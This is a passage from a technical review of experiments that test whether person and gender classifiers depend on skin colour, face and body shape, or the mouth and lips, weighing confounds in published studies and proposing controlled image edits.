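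The edit would hardly affect the output of a network that relies on such differences, even if the network did worse on dark skin because that skin contrasts little with dark hair or a dark background. This could help explain why the mode shift had less effect than optimal transport, whose formula gives no reason to change pixels outside the skin. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs to be tested directly by applying one shift to the skin alone and an equal shift to the whole photograph.

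Averaging over the edited versions may also have weakened the measured effect. A woman's new score under the mode shift averages slightly lightened versions with strongly lightened ones. If only the strongly lightened versions changed Watson's answer, the average would mostly hide the change. Plotting the score against the size of the shift would avoid this problem.

The printed rule for finding skin pixels seems to contain an error. It counts a pixel as skin if $Cr$ is between 90 and 115 and $Cb$ is between 140 and 195. The cheek pixel in the earlier table has a $Cr$ of 155 and a $Cb$ of 110, so it fails the rule, while the pale blue version made by rotating its hue passes. Swapping the two ranges classifies both pixels correctly. The mistake is probably only in the printed text, since a program that edited blue pixels would have produced obviously wrong faces.

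Even the corrected rule can include lips in the mask and leave out parts of a dark face, which is a good reason to use landmarks. The lip pixel of 180, 90 and 90 has a $Cr$ of 173 and a $Cb$ of 113, so the rule counts it as skin. Halving all three values of the cheek pixel, as darker skin or weaker light might, gives a $Cr$ of 141 and a $Cb$ of 119, which the rule rejects.

### What the experiment leaves open for a person classifier

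Neither procedure changed $Cr$ or $Cb$, so the experiment didn't test hue. A gender classifier that worked only on human skin hues could have produced the same table. Dependence on hue may matter more for a person classifier, because human skin hue could help separate people from walls and trees, while men and women have much the same range of hues.

Watson returns a gender score only if it detects a face. If darkening a portrait had prevented detection, there would have been no score to compare. That would be a serious failure for a person classifier, but it wouldn't appear in a table of gender scores. Anyone repeating the experiment should count the photographs in which the classifier detects no face.

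The result also concerns only one service, as it was in August 2018. Muthukumar and colleagues ran the lightness experiment on Watson and could see only its scores, although Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, describe it as a test of an open-source network. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, tested later gender classifiers on the original parliamentary portraits. On darker-skinned women, Microsoft's classifier was 95.9 per cent accurate and Amazon's 96.7 per cent, while a network that Qiu and colleagues trained themselves reached 80.4 per cent. They note that the companies may have trained on those portraits by then.

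### Gaps in person detection

Most of the evidence on skin colour in person detection comes from comparing error rates between groups, without editing any photographs. In an early example, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) labelled pedestrians in American street scenes as lighter-skinned or darker-skinned and tested eight detectors trained on a general collection of photographs.

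The gap depended on how closely the predicted box had to match the true one. Overlap is the area shared by the two boxes divided by the total area they cover. When a detection required an overlap of at least 0.5, average precision was 92.0 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 per cent for darker-skinned people. At 0.75, it was 67.1 and 55.9 per cent. The detectors found both groups about equally well but fitted their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A detector that needed light skin to recognise a person should have done worse on darker-skinned people at 0.5 too.

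The test set had only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people who were large enough in the picture to label. Wilson and colleagues calculate that a single detector's result for the darker-skinned group could be off by up to 17 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the two groups. All eight detectors had a gap in the same direction, but they were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so their agreement doesn't rule out an unlucky sample.

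Wilson and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. It remained when they excluded partly hidden people, at 74.6 against 62.1 per cent. For a detector trained on street scenes, the gap was 5.5 points by day and reversed at night, although the night scenes included only 15 darker-skinned people. Giving more weight to errors on darker-skinned people during training improved the results for both groups, but a gap of 5 to 6 points remained. These checks make some explanations less likely, but none of them changes a person's skin colour while keeping everything else the same.

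*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compares how often eight detectors miss darker-skinned and lighter-skinned pedestrians. The average difference was only 0.44 percentage points. None of the four detectors built specifically for pedestrians had a significant gap, but three of the four general ones did, ranging from 2.17 to 3.9 points. If 0.44 is a simple average over the eight detectors, some of the others must have had gaps in the opposite direction that partly offset these.

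The average gap grew from 0.15 points by day to 3.16 at night. A constant preference for light skin should have produced a larger gap by day. The night-time gap fits better with a detector that relies on contrast, which is low when dark skin is against a dark background. However, a preference for light skin that matters only in poor light could produce the same pattern.

Xiang and colleagues found that whether person detection is more accurate for people with darker or lighter skin can depend on the photographs. Their dataset has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who mostly described their own appearance. Detection was more accurate for people with darker skin on these images, but for people with lighter skin on FACET, an earlier dataset. Both comparisons used the same pretrained detectors, so a fixed bias toward one skin tone can't by itself explain both results.

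Xiang and colleagues used the annotations to look for other causes. Detection accuracy varied with body pose, contact with other people (such as hugging), the proportions of the image and the number of visible body points. For Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, they found no significant difference between skin tones among images with many visible body points. They infer that partly hidden bodies caused most of the gap. This is plausible, but a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller set of images.

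### Why a gap does not identify the feature

Photographs of people in different skin-tone groups also differ in other ways, which may include hairstyle, clothes, face structure, lighting and background. Any of these differences can make a classifier do worse on one group, even if it ignores skin entirely.

The parliamentary portraits provide an example with numbers. Of the darker-skinned women, 72 per cent had short hair, compared with 46 per cent of the lighter-skinned women. Watson did worse on short-haired women in both groups:

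| Watson's accuracy | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% |

Weighting these figures by the share of each hairstyle gives an accuracy of 79.8 per cent for darker-skinned women and 95.1 per cent for lighter-skinned women. These don't quite match the reported 82.5 and 98.5, so the hair figures are probably approximate. If 46 per cent of the darker-skinned women had short hair, their accuracy would be 84.2 per cent, so the difference in hair length accounts for about 4 points of the 15-point gap.

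The remaining 11 points aren't necessarily due to skin either. When Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the hair out of the portraits and trained other gender classifiers, a gap remained. Krishnan and colleagues trained five networks on a set of faces with similar numbers of Black and White women, and accuracy was still lowest for Black women, at 74.9 per cent on average. They suggest differences in facial structure as a cause. Qiu and colleagues looked at police portraits that three gender classifiers all got wrong, and mention unusual hair length and the exposure of the photograph as possible causes. Each suggestion is reasonable, but confirming it would require editing that feature alone.

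A gap in error rates is also a poor test of dependence on skin hue. Hue varies so little between people that a person classifier requiring a human skin hue might have the same error rate for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. It would still miss everyone in black-and-white photographs.

Some measures of skin tone combine hue and lightness in one number. A common one is the individual typology angle, which uses lightness $L^*$, on a scale from 0 to 100, and yellowness $b^*$:

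$$\text{ITA}=\frac{180}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)$$

Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 has the same angle, 45 degrees, as skin with a lightness of 70 and a yellowness of 20. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) compared this angle with a measure that records lightness and hue separately, using a network that recognises facial expressions. They conclude that the angle may hide worse performance on darker-skinned people. Only about 2 per cent of their photographs showed dark skin, so the size of any difference is uncertain. Grad-CAM maps also differed between skin tones, but this doesn't show that the network used colour, because the people in the groups differed in other ways too.

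Grouping people by skin tone is difficult. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) presents a dataset for sorting everyday photographs into the ten tones of the Monk scale. Methods based on simple colour measurements did not work reliably on new photographs, and a trained network did better. Darker tones are rare even in datasets made for testing fairness, so comparisons between groups often rely on few people and uncertain labels.

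A gap in miss rates can still help a researcher choose which photographs to edit. If a person classifier misses more darker-skinned people, the researcher can lighten only the skin in the missed photographs and count how many people the classifier then finds. Some of these photographs will have scored just below the threshold, so almost any edit could push them over it. The researcher should therefore also test two other edits of the same photographs: darkening the skin by an equal amount, and a sham edit that repeats the editing process without changing skin lightness. If the classifier finds 30 of 100 missed people after lightening, 5 after darkening and 4 after the sham edit, skin lightness probably contributed to many of the misses, provided that the result holds when the background's lightness is changed along with the skin's. If it finds about the same number after each edit, the cause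 is more likely to be something else in the photographs.

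## How can dependence on shape be tested?

The shape of a face includes the outline of the head, the arrangement of the eyes, nose and mouth, and the local contours of each part, such as the curve of an eyelid. A person classifier could depend on any of these, and which ones it depends on would affect which images it fails on. A hood hides the outline but doesn't change the arrangement. A face seen from the side has a different arrangement, with one eye and half a mouth. A blurred or distant face keeps its outline and arrangement but loses most of its local contours.

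### An edit for each kind of shape

| Kind of shape | Edit | What else the edit damages |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the head | Warp the picture smoothly | Bends the contours of the parts and stretches the skin texture |
| Arrangement of the parts | Cut the picture into large patches and shuffle them | Breaks the outline, adds straight edges and mixes face with background |
| Local contours | Cut the picture into small patches and shuffle them | Destroys the outline and the arrangement too, and adds more straight edges |

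The warp should mainly move pixels near the edge of the head, so that the eyes, nose and mouth stay as they are. A warped head still has a closed, curved outline, so the output of a classifier that responds to any rounded outline may hardly change. The test therefore measures dependence on a head-shaped outline specifically.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, measured how a similar edit affects texture in photographs of objects. Their grid distortion shifts the points of a regular grid and smoothly moves the pixels between them. It reduced two measures of fine texture to about 81 and 82 per cent of their original values, so warping a face probably also changes its skin texture somewhat.

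Shuffling an image moves its pixels without changing their values. A classifier that only counted skin-coloured pixels would therefore give a shuffled face the same score as the original. A large drop in the score is evidence that the classifier does not work this way.

Shuffling small patches destroys the outline and the arrangement as well as the local contours, so a fall in the score points to local contours only if the score held up when the patches were large. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also rotated each patch in place. Rotation breaks the contours but leaves each part of the face roughly where it was, so it is a better test of local contours alone.

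The right patch size depends on the size of the face. A 224-pixel photograph cut into a 3 by 3 grid has patches about 75 pixels wide. The face in the running example is 64 pixels wide, so it could fit inside one patch, and shuffling would then move it intact to another part of the picture. That would test whether the classifier needs the head to be above the body, but not whether it depends on the arrangement of the features within the face.

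A researcher can crop the photograph to a 96-pixel square around the face, leaving a margin for the outline, and enlarge the crop to 224 pixels. The face is then about 149 pixels wide and the mouth about 61. A well-placed grid of 75-pixel patches can leave the mouth whole while separating it from the eyes. The patches in a 6 by 6 grid are only about 37 pixels wide, so they always cut the mouth.

The borders between shuffled patches are a problem because they add straight lines that no face has. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these lines by laying them over the unshuffled picture. The table shows the accuracy of three object-recognition networks with an 8 by 8 grid, as a percentage of their accuracy on untouched photographs. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent convolutional network than ResNet-50.

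| Network | Grid lines only | Patches shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

Burgert and colleagues rightly conclude that the lines alone don't explain the effect of shuffling. But the lines lowered accuracy about half as much as the full shuffle did for the standard ResNet-50, and about two thirds as much for the ResNet-50 with newer training. Some of that drop may reflect real damage to shape, since the lines also interrupt contours. Anyone who shuffles patches of a face should also test the classifier on a version with the lines but no shuffling.

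### Cue conflict

For several years, the usual test of dependence on shape was cue conflict. The test combines the shape of one class with the texture of another in a single image and records which class the network predicts. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2019, using software that repaints one picture in the style of another. One of their images has the shape of an aeroplane and the texture of a clock.

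Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the design. Geirhos and colleagues used 16 classes of object and made 1,280 conflict images from 160 pictures that supplied shapes and 48 that supplied textures. If a network names the shape's class $n_s$ times and the texture's class $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

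Only answers that match the shape's class or the texture's class count. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly gave the texture's class, while people mostly gave the shape's. Many researchers took this to mean that such networks recognise objects by texture.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a cue can decide the network's answer when cues conflict without being the one the network normally relies on. Suppose a classifier computes a raw score for each class by adding the strength of that class's texture to twice the strength of its shape, and names a class only if its score is at least 1.5. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both cues have a strength of 1, so "cat" scores 3. Without the texture it scores 2, and without the shape it scores 1. The classifier therefore needs the shape, but not the texture, to recognize the cat.

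Suppose a conflict image has a cat shape with a strength of 0.5 and an elephant texture with a strength of 2. "Cat" scores 1 and "elephant" scores 2. The classifier answers "elephant" because the texture is much stronger than the shape in this image, although the same classifier depends more on shape in ordinary photographs.

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the images and procedure of 2019, and the second describes just this kind of imbalance:

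1. The textures were not pure. They also carried colours and pieces of contour from the objects they came from, so a network that followed the "texture" may have been following local shape.
2. The texture covered the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks combine evidence from across the image, so this gave the texture's class an advantage.
3. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the classes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

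Kim and colleagues tested how recognisable the cues were by asking 88 people to name the shape or the texture in individual images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes in the conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures. A network's response to a texture is hard to interpret if people can't agree on what the texture is.

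They also object to the shape-bias formula. A network that names the shape correctly in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one with 80 and 20 per cent. Low rates do occur in practice. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all their labels, the networks named the shape in only 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent on average, so most answers matched neither cue.

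Cue conflict is also harder to apply to a person classifier, which gives only one score, with no second class to compare. A researcher could record the person score for a human figure with the texture of bark and for a tree with the texture of skin. But the eight-version experiment includes both of these combinations, shape without skin and skin without shape, so the full set would be more informative.

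### Weakening one cue at a time

Suppression means weakening one kind of visual information throughout an image and measuring how much performance drops. The image contains no cues for a competing class, so the result is closer to what people usually mean by reliance. Burgert and colleagues used suppression to compare people with neural networks.

They took 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, birds and ovens. Most were the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Each photograph had five versions:

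- the original;
- one with global shape suppressed, by shuffling a 3 by 3 grid of patches;
- one with local shape suppressed, by shuffling a 6 by 6 grid;
- one with texture suppressed, by a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely keeps strong edges;
- one with colour suppressed, by converting it to greyscale.

Twenty participants saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names, which avoided the problem with the silhouettes. The networks classified the same images. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that people and networks retained.

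| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent without global shape, but only 28 per cent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape, and that the texture bias reported in 2019 may have arisen because networks were responding to pieces of contour in the textures.

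Newer training raised what a ResNet-50 retained without local shape from 28 to 62 per cent, with the same architecture. So a finding about one ResNet-50 may not hold for another trained differently. Newer methods didn't help every network, though. One version of EfficientNet, trained on a much larger collection of photographs, retained only 24 per cent.

The 28 per cent figure depends partly on the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the network's top answer whatever its probability, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36 per cent. The order of the four kinds of suppression stayed the same.

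They also suppressed two cues at once, using networks trained on ImageNet and then adapted to several collections of ordinary photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and almost gone when only colour remained. This test is useful because removing one cue at a time can miss redundancy between cues.

All of these results concern classes of object. A network that tells dogs from ovens can use different evidence from one that tells people from empty rooms, so none of the percentages apply to faces. The method still applies, and so does the reason for testing global and local shape separately. An experiment that used only the 3 by 3 grid would have found that shape mattered little to the standard ResNet-50.

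### Colour depends on the task

People lost almost no accuracy on greyscale images, and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 8 per cent of its accuracy. The largest loss was 14 per cent, for MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones. Small person classifiers may be closer to that network than to the larger ones, so the smaller losses may not be good evidence that skin colour matters little to them.

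But Burgert and colleagues found different results for other kinds of image. They trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections of medical images, including blood cells and skin lesions. Converting the images to greyscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the collections. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs also lost accuracy without colour, and they depended more on texture than the other networks did.

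The architecture was the same each time, so these differences come mainly from the images and the task. Colour helps to distinguish some tissues, but a car can be any colour. Human skin varies little in hue, so person detection may rely on colour more as the medical task does, though only testing the person classifier itself on edited images would show this.

### When the edits do equal damage

A comparison between shape and texture is fair only if the edits remove similar amounts of each. Burgert and colleagues checked their edits on scales where 1 means no change. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid reduced shape to 0.18, while a bilateral filter of nearly the same strength as the one in the main experiment reduced texture only to 0.52. The network may have lost more accuracy without local shape partly because the edits removed more shape than texture.

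Jiang and colleagues point out that such scales don't measure how much useful information is left. Moving a whole picture five pixels to one side sharply lowers its measured shape similarity, although the object remains perfectly recognisable. They propose a different scale, based on how well the categories stay apart after the edit. They describe each picture with a fixed set of measurements, chosen by hand rather than learned by the networks under test, and calculate

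$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

SDI stands for semantic degradation index, and $J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. An SDI of 0.3 means the edit reduced this ratio by 30 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues then compared Gaussian blur, an even blurring that suppresses texture, with grid distortion, which suppresses shape. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They take this as evidence that the networks depend more on texture than on shape, contrary to what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

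The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A smooth distortion bends an object's outline but leaves most of its small contours unbroken, so it mainly tests global shape. Disrupting global shape also had little effect on the standard ResNet-50's performance in the earlier experiment. Blur weakens fine contours along with texture. A network that depended mainly on local contours could therefore do badly under small-patch shuffling and blur but fairly well under smooth distortion.

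If a person classifier's score drops when a face is blurred, that is poor evidence that it used skin texture, because blurring also softens the edges of the eyelids, nostrils and lips. Smoothing only the cheeks and forehead would leave those edges unchanged.

### Faces with separate shape and surface

Computer-generated faces allow a cleaner separation, because the software stores the shape of a face apart from the colours on its surface. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (*Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, 2018) used such faces to study a network that identifies individual people. They generated 2,000 identities from a model based on scans of 872 real faces. One list of numbers determined the three-dimensional shape of each face, and another determined its surface, which they call texture. Their "texture" includes skin colour, eyebrows and lip colour, so it covers much more than the fine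 patterns the word referred to in the object experiments.

The researchers rendered 26 million pictures of these identities with different ages, expressions, angles and lighting, and trained a ten-layer network on 60 per cent of them. The network classified the identity correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of the remaining pictures. The researchers then picked two identities and added random changes to either the shape or the surface, making 10,000 altered faces of each kind.

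When the shape was altered, the network still identified the faces 100 per cent of the time. Altering the surface reduced its accuracy by about 55 per cent. People, by contrast, tend to see the altered shapes as slightly different people and the altered surfaces as the same person. Xu and colleagues then made the shape changes five times as large as the variation that defines an identity. Many of the faces looked grotesque, but the network still classified them as the original identity 97 per cent of the time for one identity and 94 per cent for the other.

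The network did use shape to some extent. When Xu and colleagues examined the raw score for each identity instead of the final answer, the score varied with some parts of the shape, including the jaw line for one face and the cheeks for the other. These variations were usually too small to change the final answer.

The result could easily be different for a person classifier. Every picture in this experiment showed a face, so the shape that all faces share was no help in telling one identity from another, though it might help distinguish a person from a lamp or a tree. The training pictures also showed each person with seven expressions, which may have trained the network to ignore changes in shape.

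The same kind of generator could test a person classifier if the researcher goes beyond the range of human faces. The software could gradually smooth a head into a featureless egg while keeping its surface colours, or keep its shape and gradually turn the surface grey. Changing the three-dimensional shape also changes the shading, so the researcher should repeat the test under soft, even light. The surface colours may also include eyebrows and lips, which would show part of the facial arrangement even on the egg.

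Some pairings of shape and surface are implausible. *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance* (2022) rendered each facial surface on three different head models. It warns that unsuitable pairings, such as a woman's facial surface on a man's head, can make a face-recognition network confuse people whose heads have similar shapes.

In an earlier experiment with the same generator, Xu, Garrod and colleagues compared a saliency map with a more detailed test (*Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*). They split each picture into five layers, from fine detail to coarse patches of light and dark. They then showed the network each layer through randomly placed soft-edged holes and recorded which visible pixels went with correct answers. Using this method, called Bubbles, they found that the network used fine details of the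 eyebrows and nose, the centre of the face at a middle scale, and the whole face at coarse scales.

A 7 by 7 class activation map of the network marked broadly the same region, but it couldn't show that the useful information there included fine lines around the eyebrows and nose as well as broad patches. Blurring confirmed that detail mattered, since removing the finest layer of detail left accuracy at 97 per cent but removing the two finest reduced it to 16 per cent. Neither test separates shape from surface, though, because an eyebrow is both a contour and a dark patch.

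The purpose of training also affects how much shape information a network keeps. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained five networks with the same basic architecture on about three million generated faces, but for different tasks, such as naming the person or redrawing the picture. They then estimated the three-dimensional shape of each face from each network's internal values. The estimates were most accurate for the two networks trained to redraw faces and less accurate for those trained only on identity.

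That study was mainly meant to predict how similar 14 people would judge random faces to be to four of their colleagues. The networks that kept the most shape information predicted these judgements best, while the faces' surface settings could not predict them. So shape mattered to the people, but this doesn't show that it affected any network's own decisions. A person classifier trained only on the labels "person" and "no person" only has to keep as much shape information as those labels require.

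### Whole bodies

Many person classifiers take the whole body as input, and the outline of the legs may matter more to them than anything on the face. For each of 17 body points, Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared how often eight detectors missed pedestrians when the point was hidden and when it was visible. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a point on the lower body was hidden, compared with 12.2 points higher for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

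Like an occlusion map, these figures are about regions rather than shape itself, because a parked car that hides someone's legs also hides their trousers and shoes.

The small figure for the head is also easy to misread, because the study counts a point as hidden even when the person's own body hides it. The nose of someone facing away from the camera counts as hidden, although the outline of the head is fully visible. The detectors found people seen from behind slightly more often than people facing the camera, which makes hidden facial points look less important than a covered head would be.

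The scoring may exaggerate the effect of hidden legs. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the reference box by at least half. If the reference box covers the whole body and a detector draws its box around the visible upper 45 per cent, the overlap is 0.45 and the person counts as missed. If only the head is hidden, a box around the rest of the body still overlaps by well over 0.8.

The detectors also varied widely. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 6.4 points for Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector in the study, and by 32.9 points for YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector.

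Comparing poses comes closer to testing dependence on shape, because pose changes the outline without hiding the legs. The detectors missed people with straight legs close together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or a knee bent, and people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. Both results would make sense if the detectors depended on the outline of the body. But these comparisons are between different people, and those standing with their legs together may more often be in crowds or in shadow. Posing one generated figure with its legs together and then apart, in the same clothes and the same street, would remove the differences in person and surroundings.

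## How can dependence on the mouth and lips be tested?

A person classifier that uses "the mouth" could be using the presence of a mouth, its shape, or the colour of the lips and their contrast with the skin. A classifier that depends on a mouth being present will miss people in masks and scarves. One that depends on a particular shape, such as a closed and level mouth, may miss people who are shouting or turned to the side. One that depends on red lips will do worse on black-and-white photographs and on people whose lips are close in colour to their skin.

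### An edit for each feature

| Feature | Edit | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a mouth | Fill the mouth in with plausible skin | The rest of the face, including its outline |
| Shape of the mouth | Widen, narrow or bend the closed lips | The colours of the lips and skin |
| Colour of the lips | Recolour the lips | The outline of the lips |

To fill in the mouth, the researcher extends the texture and shading of the surrounding skin over it so that no edge shows. A face without a mouth is still a strange picture, so the researcher should also use the same tool to replace a patch of cheek of the same size. This shows how much of any fall in the classifier's score comes from the editing itself.

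Shape edits should keep the mouth closed. Opening it exposes teeth and a dark interior, which changes the colours as well as the shape.

Lips differ from skin in brightness and hue, and recolouring can remove either difference. The table uses the lip pixel and the cheek pixel from the earlier examples.

| Lips | Red, green, blue | Brightness | Remaining difference from the skin |
|---|---|---|---|
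| Original | 180, 90, 90 | 117 | Darker and redder |
| With the skin's hue | 154, 104, 84 | 117 | Darker |
| With the skin's brightness | 226, 136, 136 | 163 | Redder |
| With the skin's colour | 200, 150, 130 | 163 | None |

The last version also removes most of the lips' outline, because the outline is visible only where lips and skin differ. The dark line between the lips may be all that remains. Changing the colour preserves the shape only if some contrast is left, so the two middle versions are the safer tests of colour.

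Suppose filling in the mouth lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.70. If recolouring and reshaping the lips, alone or together, hardly change the score, the classifier probably responds to any mouth. If giving the lips the skin's hue also lowers the score to 0.70, the classifier probably responds to a mouth only when the lips are red.

### Why a grey box is a poor test

Putting a grey box over the mouth is much easier, but the box also hides too much skin. The mouth in the running example is 26 pixels wide and 10 high. A box of 32 by 16 pixels covers it with a margin of 3 pixels, and at least half of the 512 pixels in the box are skin. The box also adds an object with four straight edges, which might lower the score even if the classifier ignored mouths.

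In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne made saliency maps for face-recognition networks by covering small parts of a face. Their maps were more accurate when the fill was a blurred copy of the image than when it was grey.

If a researcher does use a box, an identical box on the cheek is a useful comparison. Suppose the score falls to 0.80 with the box on the mouth, to 0.83 with the box on the cheek, and only to 0.93 when skin replaces the mouth. Most of the fall to 0.80 would then have little to do with the mouth.

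### Masked faces

A surgical mask is a real-life version of the box. Much of the evidence on masks comes from face detectors, which detect faces rather than whole people.

Golob (2022), in *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance*, added simulated masks to four collections of photographs and counted how many of the faces two detectors found. The first, a convolutional network, found 98.5 per cent of the faces without masks and 77.8 per cent with them. The second, which describes an image by the directions of its edges, found 89.0 per cent without masks and 64.7 per cent with them.

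Golob concludes that the areas under the mask, such as the mouth and nose, hold significant information for detection. They probably do, but the masks also hid the cheeks and chin and added edges. Missing skin colour probably doesn't explain the edge-based detector's losses, since flat skin has hardly any edges, but the added edges could.

Iqbal, Shekar and Mishra (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Face Detection Algorithms for Masked Face Detection*, tested seven detectors trained on ordinary faces. They blacked out the lower half of every labelled face instead of using a program to draw masks, because such programs have to find the face first and sometimes put the mask in the wrong place. The best accuracy was 84 per cent on the easy photographs, 80 per cent on the medium ones and 59 per cent on the hard ones, which include many small or partly hidden faces. RetinaFace, which had the best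 results on the easy and medium sets, scored above 90 per cent on all three sets before the faces were blacked out.

So these detectors could often find a face without a visible mouth. Some of the remaining evidence may have come from outside the face, because RetinaFace also predicts where the torso is and uses its position to determine whether there is a face above it. A person classifier can also use the torso, so it may be less sensitive to masks.

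Another widely used detector, MTCNN, locates the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth as part of its task. *Masked Face Dataset Generation and Masked Face Recognition* (2023) reports that it often failed on faces with simulated masks, and attributes this to the covered nose and mouth. This is plausible, but RetinaFace also learned to locate those points and did much better. In the comparison by Iqbal and colleagues, the seven detectors ranked in the same order with and without the blackout on each of the three sets, and MTCNN was always last, so its trouble with masks may partly reflect its general weakness.

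Training on masked faces can reduce the errors that masks cause. *Real-time Face Mask Detection in Video Data* (2021) notes that MTCNN might miss a face with a mask and other coverings, such as sunglasses or a hat. A network trained on masked faces learned to detect them directly. Golob found a similar effect in face recognition. The accuracy of a network that identified ten people fell from 96.6 to 86.7 per cent when the faces wore masks, and rose to 95.2 per cent after further training on masked faces. A person classifier's dependence on the mouth may therefore change with its training photographs, and a result for one version may not apply to the next.

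### The smallest part that keeps the answer

One can test whether a classifier needs the mouth by removing it. In their last experiment, after testing skin lightness and hair length, Muthukumar and colleagues instead asked how little of a face is enough to preserve the original gender classification.

They looked for an image $\Delta$, containing as little of the face as possible, that the network would still classify as it had classified the whole portrait. With two classes, the search minimises

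$$c\,\max\big(s_{\text{other}}(\Delta)-s_{\text{original}}(\Delta),\,-\kappa\big)+\beta\lVert\Delta\rVert_1+\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $s_{\text{original}}$ is the raw score for the answer given to the whole portrait, and $s_{\text{other}}$ is the raw score for the other gender. The first term rewards the original answer's lead, up to $\kappa=10$. The other two terms penalise the remaining pixel values, with $\beta=0.1$, and $c$ balances the reward against these penalties. A pixel therefore stays only if it supports the original answer enough to outweigh its penalty.

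For women, the search mainly kept the lips, eyes and cheeks, while for men it kept the nose and forehead. The women's lips looked pink or red, and their cheekbones were prominent.

Muthukumar and colleagues offer two explanations for these images. The first is that the shape of the lips and cheekbones differs on average between women of European and African descent, so a network trained mainly on European faces may do worse on African ones. The second is make-up, which the celebrities in the training photographs probably wore more heavily than most people do. Both explanations may be true, but as with the highlighted face, the images can't separate them, because a patch of red lips has both a shape and a colour.

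A simple follow-up would be to recolour the lips in the small image to match the skin's hue and run the network again. If the output was still "female", the lips' redness wasn't necessary. If the output changed, their shape wasn't enough.

The search may also favour some parts of the face for reasons unrelated to gender. Keeping a darker part adds a smaller penalty. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1, keeping the example lip pixel at full strength adds 0.89, while the cheek pixel adds 1.41. The network must also classify an empty image as male or female, and if it already leans towards "male", less evidence is enough to produce that answer. Muthukumar and colleagues describe the patterns for correctly classified faces, so these don't directly show why the network misclassified some women.

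The search also used a different classifier from the lightness test. The search needed access to a network's internal values, which Watson didn't provide, so Muthukumar and colleagues trained a small network on 162,768 celebrity photographs. This network classified 70.5 per cent of the darker-skinned women correctly, compared with Watson's 82.5 per cent. Because the two results come from different classifiers, they don't show that any one classifier both ignores skin lightness and relies on lips.

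The same search could find the smallest part of a photograph that a person classifier still scores as a person. If the lips alone were enough, the researcher would then have to reshape and recolour them to find out why.

### Separate controls for shape and colour

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, built separate controls for mouth shape, lip colour and skin colour. They used StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a long list of numbers into a realistic face. Most changes to the list affect several features together, so the researchers looked for directions of change that alter only one property.

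Suppose $h$ measures some property of the face, such as the positions of points around the mouth, and $J$ contains the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the numbers in the list. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $n$, the squared change in the property is approximately

$$\alpha^2\,n^{\top}J^{\top}J\,n$$

A direction changes the property when this value is large and preserves it when the value is nearly zero. For mouth shape, Li and colleagues chose directions that moved the points around the mouth but preserved the other facial points and the colours of the face. For lip colour, they chose directions that changed the average colour of the lips but preserved the rest of the face's appearance. They built the skin-colour control in the same way.

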